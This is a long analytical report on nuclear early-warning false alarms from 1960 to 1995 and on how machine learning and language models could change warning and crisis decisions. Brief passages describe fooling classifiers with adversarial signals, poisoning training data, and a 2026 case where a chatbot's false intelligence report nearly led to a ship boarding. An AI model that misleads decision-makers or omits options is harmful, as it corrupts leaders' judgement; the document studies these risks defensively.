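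Two of the four false warnings had nothing to do with computer faults. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile from a submarine. The Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom said the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included four real missile launches. Odom noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two false warnings were the NORAD alarms of November 1979 and June 1980.

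Writers on nuclear risk often cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in US systems. This is the number of display conferences, called to evaluate possible threats, that NORAD recorded from 1977 to 1984, including the 78 from 1979. The yearly number rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983 and averaged 144, or one every two and a half days. There were also 20,784 routine conferences over the eight years. Most of the 1,152 were short calls between duty officers, and some concerned real Soviet launches that proved to be tests. The count therefore gives a fair idea of how often officers had to judge a doubtful signal, but very little idea of how often war was near.

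### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The first radar station of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System began operating at Thule, Greenland, at the start of October 1960. On 5 October it set off a level-five alarm, then the highest on NORAD's scale. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, the radar registered something passing through the lower of its two beams and, 20 minutes later, through the upper one.

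The object was the rising moon. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return, and an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses, so a computer can match the echo to a later pulse and place the moon only a few thousand miles away. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but nobody seems to have thought of the moon.

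NORAD's staff doubted the alarm because the computer, which should have predicted impact points for real missiles, predicted none. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues write in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that SAC also treated the alarm as false. The officers could not check it against a second sensor because the sister radars in Alaska and England were unfinished and the first operational warning satellite was more than ten years away. Neither history records how long the officers took to dismiss the alarm or mentions any alert of the forces.

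Popular accounts add two dramatic details that don't appear in the two official histories. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the signals indicated an attack with 99.9% certainty. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is, and relaxes on hearing that he is at the United Nations in New York. Khrushchev was in New York that week, so the exchange may have happened, but the missing impact points are the better-documented reason for doubting the warning.

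Engineers added a filter to keep the moon's echoes out of the computer. Later false alarms came from vehicles driving near the antennas and test equipment, and then from satellites and their debris. Ray reports that the Air Force had fixed each of these problems by the summer of 1961.

### Exercise data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official account. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles of all kinds.

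The best-known explanation, which PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* repeats, is that somebody put a training tape into the live computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

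Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. They received some satellite and radar data directly rather than through NORAD's computers. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the coastal radars had detected no submarine missiles. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, and Brown says its members dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. But according to a heading in a National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Brown's version fits better with the fact that nobody called the conference that would have included the president.

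About ten fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown had the operational reports, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

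The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the alarm from American newspapers, if not earlier. He wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The reply called parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

Brown told Carter that the error could not happen again because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. Within four months, simulated data was treated as real twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that a new west-coast radar classed a simulated target as real on 5 March, and that an operator in Australia, following wrong instructions, set a switch that sent out test data as real on 6 March. Officers recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted. NORAD then opened a separate building for testing. The GAO, Congress's auditor,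 judged in 1981 that this should prevent another error like November's.

### A failed chip, 1980

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles flying towards the United States. The count soon jumped to 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed. NORAD's screens showed no missiles.

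NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message to confirm that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the device that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see this because their screens received data by a different route, and they had no display of what they were sending.

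All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater explain that no sensor had detected anything, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the posts were seeing different attacks. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, says the right people recognised the error in two to three minutes. But the alert at SAC lasted 33 minutes because officers kept searching for the source while new false numbers arrived.

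SAC had sent its crews to their bombers and tankers within two minutes and told them to start the engines. This was its normal precaution even when the data were doubtful, since a bomber on the ground is easy to destroy. No SAC aircraft taxied or took off, but the Pacific Command's airborne command post did take off because its procedures called for it whenever the Pentagon held a threat assessment conference.

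The same fault had produced a six-second display of 2,020 missiles on 28 May. After 3 June, programmers installed a routine to catch it, and NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause. On the afternoon of 6 June the false numbers returned, the new routine did not stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes, and NORAD then moved to a back-up computer.

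That August, in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Brown told Carter that experts were nearly certain which chip had failed but did not know why. The system contained 552 broadly similar circuit boards. Brown added a stronger error check, the cyclic redundancy code. The sender calculates a short number from each message's contents, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. NORAD also got an alarm that sounded whenever a warning went out, and the test message no longer looked like an attack report. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) records new rules under which SAC would not prepare its aircraft until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or SAC received direct sensor data. The GAO later put the cost of fixing the chip and the testing problems at over $16 million.

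### The night call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, later defence secretary, describes in his 1996 memoir how Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

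This call more likely came in June 1980 than on 9 November 1979, the date the National Security Archive gave it. Gates's explanation that somebody had loaded exercise tapes does point to the November alarm, and UPI (2019) also links the call to that alarm, which it places at 3 a.m. But Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), puts the November alarm at 8:50 a.m. in Colorado, nearly eleven in Washington. The June alarm began in the middle of the night, the numbers in Gates's story resemble the strings of twos on the June screens, and Odom wrote of the June conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and he may have combined the call from one incident with the cause of another.

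### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new Oko satellites signalled that the United States had launched a land-based missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre south of Moscow that received the warning.

Oko satellites flew in elongated orbits and watched the American missile fields from the side, so that a rocket's exhaust would stand out against dark space. That night the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up unusually. Sunlight reflected off high clouds, and the computer misidentified it as exhaust.

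Petrov expected a real first strike to be overwhelming. He later told the *Washington Post* that nobody would begin a war with "only five missiles", according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. He also distrusted the new system. He had no other sensor to consult in time, because Soviet ground radars could not see over the horizon. After about five minutes he decided the alarm was probably false, but he only knew he was right when no missiles arrived.

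People disagree about how close this came to a launch. Petrov had no authority to fire anything. His superiors reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. The AI Incident Database notes that accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors about the alarm. He said he reported it to them as a malfunction. Bruce Blair argued that the whole Soviet system was geared to expect an attack and retaliate quickly, in a year when its leaders feared an American surprise strike. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a warning from one source could never have led to a launch, because the rules required confirmation from other systems such as radar.

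Both may be right. If the rule was as the mission described, a report of an attack from Petrov would not have been enough to start a war. But a gravely ill leader would still have had to consider how to respond while his staff waited to see whether the radars confirmed the attack, and nobody knows what he would have done. Petrov's decision removed a serious danger, but the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence.

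Soviet engineers later corrected the fault by cross-checking the satellites with one in a different orbit. Petrov said investigators reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook during the alarm.

### The Norwegian research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket climb from the direction of the Norwegian coast. It resembled a missile from an American submarine.

Norwegian and American scientists had launched the rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was a four-stage Black Brant XII, larger than the research rockets that usually flew from there. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

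These officers were less reassured by a single missile than Petrov had been by five, because Russian planners feared that an attack might open with one warhead exploding high in the atmosphere to blind the radars. The officers tracked the rocket until its path showed that it would not land in Russia. The alert lasted about eight minutes of the rocket's 24-minute flight.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had consulted the military. His statement is the main public evidence for this, and he had reason to want to look in command because the war in Chechnya was going badly. If his account is right, no other known false alarm has taken a head of state so far into the launch procedure.

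Governments revised how they pass on notices of rocket launches. The United States and Russia also agreed to share warning data through a joint centre in Moscow, but the centre never opened.

### What exposed the errors

| Incident | What the system reported | Cause | Main evidence against it | Time | Furthest known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Missile alarm at the highest level | Echoes from the moon | No predicted impact points | Not recorded | None recorded |
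| NORAD, November 1979 | Mass attack | Test software on live screens | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Under 6 minutes | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Failed chip | No sensor reports, and screens that disagreed | 2–3 minutes to recognise, 33 to end the alert | Bomber crews started engines; a command aircraft took off |
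| Oko satellites, 1983 | 5 missiles | Sunlight on clouds | An attack too small to be plausible | About 5 minutes | Disputed |
| Norway, 1995 | 1 missile | Research rocket | A path that would not end in Russia | About 8 minutes | President opened his briefcase, by his own account |

In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked correctly but the computers processing their data produced false warnings, so officers who could see the sensor data directly could check the warnings against it. They could see it only because engineers had built separate lines to carry it, and those lines did not cover every sensor. Hart and Goldwater explain that satellites and the newest coastal radars reported to all four command posts, while the other radars, including those at Thule, reported only to NORAD. SAC could therefore check a false warning of a submarine attack against two kinds of sensor, but for a false warning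 of an attack by land-based missiles, it had only the satellites and what NORAD reported.

Raw data would have helped much less in 1960, 1983 and 1995, when the sensors detected something real and the system misidentified it. The remedy is a second kind of sensor, since sunlight that triggers a false alarm from an infrared satellite does not show up on radar. No second kind was available in 1960, and although the Soviet Union had radar in 1983, it could not have detected missiles until much of the time for a decision had passed.

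The small size of an apparent attack is weak evidence that the warning is false. It reassured Petrov because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, but a single missile worried the Russian officers in 1995 because they had a theory of why an enemy might fire just one. Judging by size would not have helped in November 1979 either, because the people who wrote the test scenario had made it look like a real Soviet attack.

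How much political context helps people recognize a false warning also depends on the moment, and it helps least in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to act on a warning. Relations between Moscow and Washington were fairly good in 1995, which made a surprise attack hard to believe. In 1983 they were very bad, and an officer who judged the alarm by the news would have been more inclined to believe it.

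Petrov's doubt mattered so much because he was one officer at a single point in the warning chain. In the American cases, officers at several command posts reached the same conclusion from partly separate data, so the result depended less on which officers were on duty.

### Design or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980. They thought "the total system worked properly" because people caught the electronic errors. According to Brown, a team of outside computer experts agreed that the June events could not by themselves have led to the use of nuclear weapons. Starting bombers' engines was also a much smaller step than sending them to their targets, and SAC had routinely kept armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s.

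The repeated faults give this reading some support. Officers recognised the test data of March 1980 at once, and the alert of 6 June lasted half as long as the one three days earlier. But each repeat came after officials had installed a fix or declared the problem solved. The GAO found in 1985 that NORAD had dealt with the faults behind earlier false reports, yet false reports "have not stopped".

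Sagan sees a deeper problem in the same events. He draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small faults in complex systems with closely linked parts will sometimes combine in ways that nobody foresaw. He argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and so avoided asking why the design let one fault reach several command posts. He also points out that the timing of the false alarms was lucky. If one had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

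That coincidence is plausible. The Soviet launches near the Kuril Islands came nine days after the second of the two test-data errors in March 1980. If the launches and the error had happened together, officers who checked another sensor might have found apparent confirmation of an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists makes the same point about November 1979, and adds that a breakdown in communications would also have been dangerous.

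One side's precaution can also look to the other side like preparation for war. In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond, starting a chain reaction. A Pentagon official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The Soviet news agency Tass, quoted in The Press (1980), said the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes. Tass was writing propaganda, but Soviet officers could not know how many American safeguards remained before a launch.

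Frequent false alarms also threaten the "always" side of the dilemma. Brown worried that they would lead officers to ignore a real attack. The staff seemed confused even after they had identified the June data as false, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that followed a false alarm.

American checks were good at catching computer faults in peacetime. No alarm in 1979 or 1980 reached a conference with the president, and several things would have had to go wrong together for one to do so. There is much less evidence about how the checks handle sensor misreadings, or any false alarm during a crisis. The two best-known sensor misreadings happened in Moscow, where fewer checks stood between the error and the leadership. Calm periods are also far more common than crises, so one would expect a long run of harmless alarms even if the checks would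 fail in a crisis.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if one of these alarms had led to a nuclear exchange, there might be nobody left to study it. The cases available to study would all have ended well whether the systems were reliable or just lucky. Secrecy limits those cases further. Outsiders did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012, Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, and almost nothing is public about false alarms in China, India or Pakistan.

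## What AI would change in early warning

Computers already do much of the work of early warning. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, they indicated a Soviet attack, and officers rejected the warnings after checking other evidence. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, would change what officers see and how soon they see it. It could also leave them with less other evidence to check.

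### What is automatic today

The United States has used computers to interpret warning data since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network turned radar echoes into tracks of approaching bombers. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces the practice through the Arctic missile-warning radars, which filtered out clutter automatically, to the infrared satellites of the 1970s, which distinguished missile exhaust from background heat. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellite system did this by matching each new heat source against signatures from earlier Soviet launches.

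*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, reports that radars in Greenland and Alaska automatically calculated a missile's launch point, path, impact point and time of impact, and that newer coastal radars began tracking objects without an operator. None of this needs AI. A ballistic missile coasts once its engines stop, so its position and velocity determine where it will land.

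In the mid-1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, sensors sent launch data to NORAD automatically, and the command director there judged whether the launch was a threat. The work is divided in much the same way now. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that rule-based software identifies a launch and its path, and that human operators then validate the result. This software always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it.

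The best-documented newer tool is NORAD's Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner say it has helped operators assess threats faster, because the data was previously held in separate systems. It is still some way from software that could judge whether a nuclear attack is under way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a record of a workshop with 30 specialists, says that the United States uses older, rule-based AI to combine warning data and is probably exploring machine learning. Much of the equipment is too old to run modern AI. Nuclear uses of AI are also "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, according to Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

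### What machine learning would add

Rule-based software might classify a bright spot as a missile if it is hot enough, moves fast enough and lasts long enough. A machine-learning classifier instead trains on many recorded launches, fires and reflections to find the combination of features that best separates them, including features no engineer thought of. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software like this for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

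Any detector can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. If engineers change only the detector's sensitivity, reducing one error increases the other. Marsh argues that this trade-off is unavoidable, but software that extracts more information from the same signal can reduce both errors. This is the best technical argument for machine learning in early warning, because such software would ease the always/never dilemma instead of reducing one risk by increasing the other.

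A more ambitious plan is to combine data from different sensors. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a system that would merge live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the system must turn incoming data into results within five seconds, and preferably two. Its alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst or straight into automated processes. The request describes what the Pentagon wants to buy, not something it already has. It concerns missile defence and threats in space rather than nuclear warning, but nuclear warning often relies on the same radars and satellites.

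Machine learning might also improve estimates of an attack's size and target. A hypersonic glider can turn in flight, so simple physics cannot predict where it will land, but a model could estimate which targets it can still reach and which of those are likely. Hays expects AI to help separate warheads from decoys and to pass the tracking of each object between sensors as some fail. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile paths from clutter.

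Agahi adds that AI could expose a fault by noticing when a sensor's readings look wrong, before anyone mistakes the fault for an attack. Sometimes a much simpler tool is enough. After the 1980 chip failure, engineers protected NORAD's messages with an ordinary error-checking code.

### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Fewer false alarms would help, but how much anyone should believe an alarm also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. A worked example shows this, using assumed numbers rather than estimates of the real risk.

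Suppose the warning system produces 144 serious false alarms a year. That matches the yearly average of NORAD's conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1984, though Marsh objects to counting every such conference as a false alarm. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. Every real attack is assumed to set off one alarm, and a second sensor, where there is one, is assumed always to confirm it. The share of alarms that are real is then:

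expected real alarms ÷ (expected real alarms + expected false alarms)

In an ordinary year this is 0.001 ÷ 144.001, or about 7 in a million. In a crisis week with three false alarms and a 1-in-10 chance of attack, the share rises to 0.1 ÷ 3.1, or about 3%. An ordinary week also has about three false alarms (144 ÷ 52 is 2.8), so the equipment is performing no differently, and the alarms are more believable only because an attack is more likely.

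A second sensor changes the result far more, provided it fails for different reasons.

| Crisis week | Expected false alarms | Expected real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 3.1 = 3% |
| Confirmed by an independent sensor that wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000 | 3 × 0.001 = 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.103 = 97% |
| Confirmed by a sensor that shares software with the first and wrongly confirms 1 in 10 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 25% |

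If the two sensors are independent, an alarm in the crisis week that the second sensor confirms is almost certainly real. But if shared software makes the second sensor repeat a tenth of the first one's mistakes, three out of four confirmed alarms are false.

Better accuracy would not easily make up for a loss of independence between sensors. Suppose AI cut the first sensor's false alarms tenfold, from 3 to 0.3, but the sensors shared software. The expected number of confirmed false alarms would be 0.03, and the share of confirmed alarms that are real would be 0.1 ÷ 0.13, or 77%, compared with 97% for the older, noisier sensor with an independent partner. AI would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold to get back to 97%, because the shared software made wrong confirmations a hundred times more common. Independence between sensors therefore matters more than the accuracy of any one of them.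 Engineers usually improve accuracy gradually, but a common fault can remove most of a second sensor's value at once.

Even with independent confirmation, fewer than 1% of confirmed alarms would be real in a calm, ordinary year. The expected number of confirmed false alarms is 144 × 0.001 = 0.144 a year, or about one every seven years. Officers who consider the political situation are therefore using evidence that the sensors cannot provide.

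The 97% figure assumes that the second sensor confirms every real attack. If the sensor confirmed only nine in ten, the figure would barely change, but under a rule that required confirmation, one real attack in ten would go unconfirmed, which is a failure on the "always" side of the dilemma.

### One model reading every sensor

American warning practice relies on satellites and radars, which provide independent evidence because they work on different physical principles. This safeguard works only if someone can still see the two results separately. A single model that combines them into one score could weaken it.

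A fault in the model would affect everything that passes through it, as the test software did in 1979. Training can also make the model's reading of one sensor depend on another. In past data, a satellite detection of a launch towards a radar would usually have come before a radar track, so a model could learn to expect the track and treat faint radar noise as confirmation. The officer would then see two sensors agreeing, although the evidence came only from the satellite.

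Using two models would help, but they may not be fully independent. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2014) reported that images altered to fool one neural network often fooled others, including networks trained on different data.

Combining sensor data can be reasonable, as in the calculation above, and a well-built model might do it better than a tired officer. The danger comes from treating the combined score as separate confirmation, or from removing the direct feeds that officers used in 1979 and 1980. A safer design would keep a separate judgement for each type of sensor and show the combined estimate beside them. This costs money and loses some of the simplicity that helped make a single picture attractive.

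Hays also warns that the large new groups of tracking satellites will supply more data than the few expensive satellites now in use, but of mixed quality. Some of the new systems have not gone through the strict certification required for nuclear command. More satellites would help against a fault or odd viewing angle that affects only one of them, but even a hundred infrared sensors would not protect against errors in the software that processes all their data.

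### Rare events, deception and false confidence

No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so no model can learn from one. Engineers have recordings of many test flights and space launches, which are good data for training software to tell a rocket from a forest fire. For an actual attack they have to rely on simulations, which contain what their designers expect an enemy to do. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought AI most useful where stakes are low, real data are plentiful and people can check the results. Spotting a rocket comes much closer to those conditions than recognising a nuclear attack.

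The sensor errors described earlier came from events that nobody had prepared for, such as the rising moon in 1960 and the sunlit clouds that Petrov's satellites reported as missiles. A classifier that can choose only between "missile" and "not a missile" must label a new kind of event as one or the other. Engineers can add a third answer for unfamiliar signals, but the software may not give that answer when a new event resembles a familiar one.

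An enemy can also create misleading signals on purpose. Athalye and colleagues showed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) that a specially designed pattern on a 3D-printed turtle made an image classifier label it a rifle from almost every angle. An attacker who could fool a warning system in a similar way might hide a real launch, while a third country or a terrorist group might prefer to fake one. Manipulating heat and radar signals at long range to fool secret software would be much harder than fooling a public image classifier. Attackers could also slip false examples into the training data, which the workshop participants considered a serious risk.

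Machine-learning systems can be wrong and report high confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the networks tested were right less often than their scores implied. A simple adjustment largely fixed this, but it needs test data that resemble the cases the system will encounter. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that the scores became less reliable as the data moved away from the training examples. To check a warning system's score of "97% likely to be an attack", engineers would have to look back at many events with that score and count the attacks, but there are no nuclear attacks to count.

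Such a score also depends on an assumption about how likely an attack was before the alarm. In the worked example, the same signal from one sensor meant a 7-in-a-million chance of an attack in an ordinary year and a 3% chance in a crisis. The officers need to know what the software assumes, or they may count the crisis twice, once in the machine's score and again in their own judgement.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

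During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and damaged it.

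In both fatal cases the computer misidentified the aircraft, classing the Tornado as a missile diving at the battery's radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the rules for recognising such a missile were too broad and that the aircraft's electronic identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider view of the airspace.

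Writers often cite these shootdowns as examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make people doubt it. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. But in the Tornado case, the Patriot crew also had very little other evidence to check the computer against, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

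The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, Patriot was likely to misidentify one eventually, even if the chance for each was very small. The same reasoning applies to nuclear warning, although a nuclear warning officer cannot fire weapons and works with several other command posts.

### What experiments on military users found

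Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to use features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared their results with those of 702 young people of similar education from nine countries who had done the same task three years earlier.

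In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. The researchers estimated that the rates in rounds with wrong advice were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets were less easily misled, though the study cannot show whether training was the reason.

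Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice about 44% of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change anything. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of the 1,180 easier rounds should have included it, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them.

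*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger experiment with serving personnel, also found distrust. It gave participants a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli participants tended to resist the AI's advice, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. They resisted less when the advice came with an explanation, which helps if the advice is right but could do harm if it is wrong.

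These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. They are less relevant to nuclear warning, where an officer might see one terrifying alarm after years of accurate results. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. AI that removed nearly all false alarms would create that consistency. It would also deprive officers of practice in judging doubtful signals, which those on duty in 1980 had to do every few days. The West Point experiment also did not test whether people overlook a threat because the machine gives no alert, which in early warning would mean missing a real attack.

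Distrusting a computer can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Hays uses the case to warn against automation that leaves too little time to think. Kahn and colleagues use it as an example of algorithm aversion because, they say, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft and the crew rejected the result. Both readings are possible, because the crew was hurried and also trusted its own mistaken judgement over better data. Telling the crew to be more sceptical of machines would not have helped.

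### Would leaders use the extra minutes to think?

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it would give the president more time. Hays writes that clearer and more certain data could allow longer conferences with more people. Faster checks could also end a false alarm before it reaches the president. Marsh describes an earlier mathematical model in which accidental war begins when officers take too long to resolve an alarm and leaders feel they must use their missiles or lose them. On that view, dismissing false alarms faster makes war less likely.

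AI could give the president meaningfully more time to deliberate. In Blair's timetable, the warning teams take about three minutes to assess the first satellite data. If AI made that assessment almost instant, and each later step started three minutes earlier, the president would have about ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. In an attack from a nearby submarine, the first briefing would otherwise end just as the president had to decide, so those three minutes would be the only time to think.

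AI cannot make ground radars detect missiles below the horizon, so radar confirmation would come no sooner even if software processed the satellite data faster. An earlier briefing would give the president more time with evidence from only one kind of sensor. A president who waited for the radar could use the extra time to prepare, but one who decided soon after the briefing would be deciding earlier and with less evidence. A high confidence score might encourage an early decision.

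Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that AI analysis could push leaders to decide faster, with less deliberation. STRATCOM's aim of speeding up human decisions could mean giving people more time to think or having them decide sooner. According to the workshop report, nobody has tested AI's promised gain in decision time against other ways of gaining that time.

Some of those other ways need no new software. Commanders could wait for the radar data before recommending a launch, which would reserve the saved minutes for checking the warning. A president willing to absorb an attack and retaliate with submarines would gain far more than three minutes, but would risk losing the silo-based missiles.

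## AI-written intelligence and advice in a crisis

Officers who judge a missile warning rely partly on intelligence, and the president relies on advisers' views of the enemy and on options that planners wrote earlier. AI can influence all of this without being connected to the launch system. Military staff increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, which write answers, reports and plans on request. If an LLM misreads a document, a false belief can reach a leader's briefing even if every radar and launch code works properly.

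A false belief of this kind also changes how people interpret a later alarm. In the worked example of a warning system, an alarm confirmed by an independent second sensor was almost certainly false in a calm year but almost certainly real in a crisis week. If a mistaken intelligence report convinced officers in a calm year that they were in a crisis, they would trust a confirmed alarm that was almost certainly false.

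Reports about an enemy's intentions are the hardest to check, because no sensor can detect an intention. Analysts infer intentions from speeches, troop movements and intercepted messages, and LLMs can quickly read and summarise this kind of material. LLMs could also affect which options a president sees. If staff used an LLM to draft or summarise the ready-made strike plans and it left out a cautious option, a president under attack might not learn of that option in time.

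### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because a chatbot's mistake had led them to believe the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

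According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Commanders planned an interception, armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials checked the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and called the operation off.

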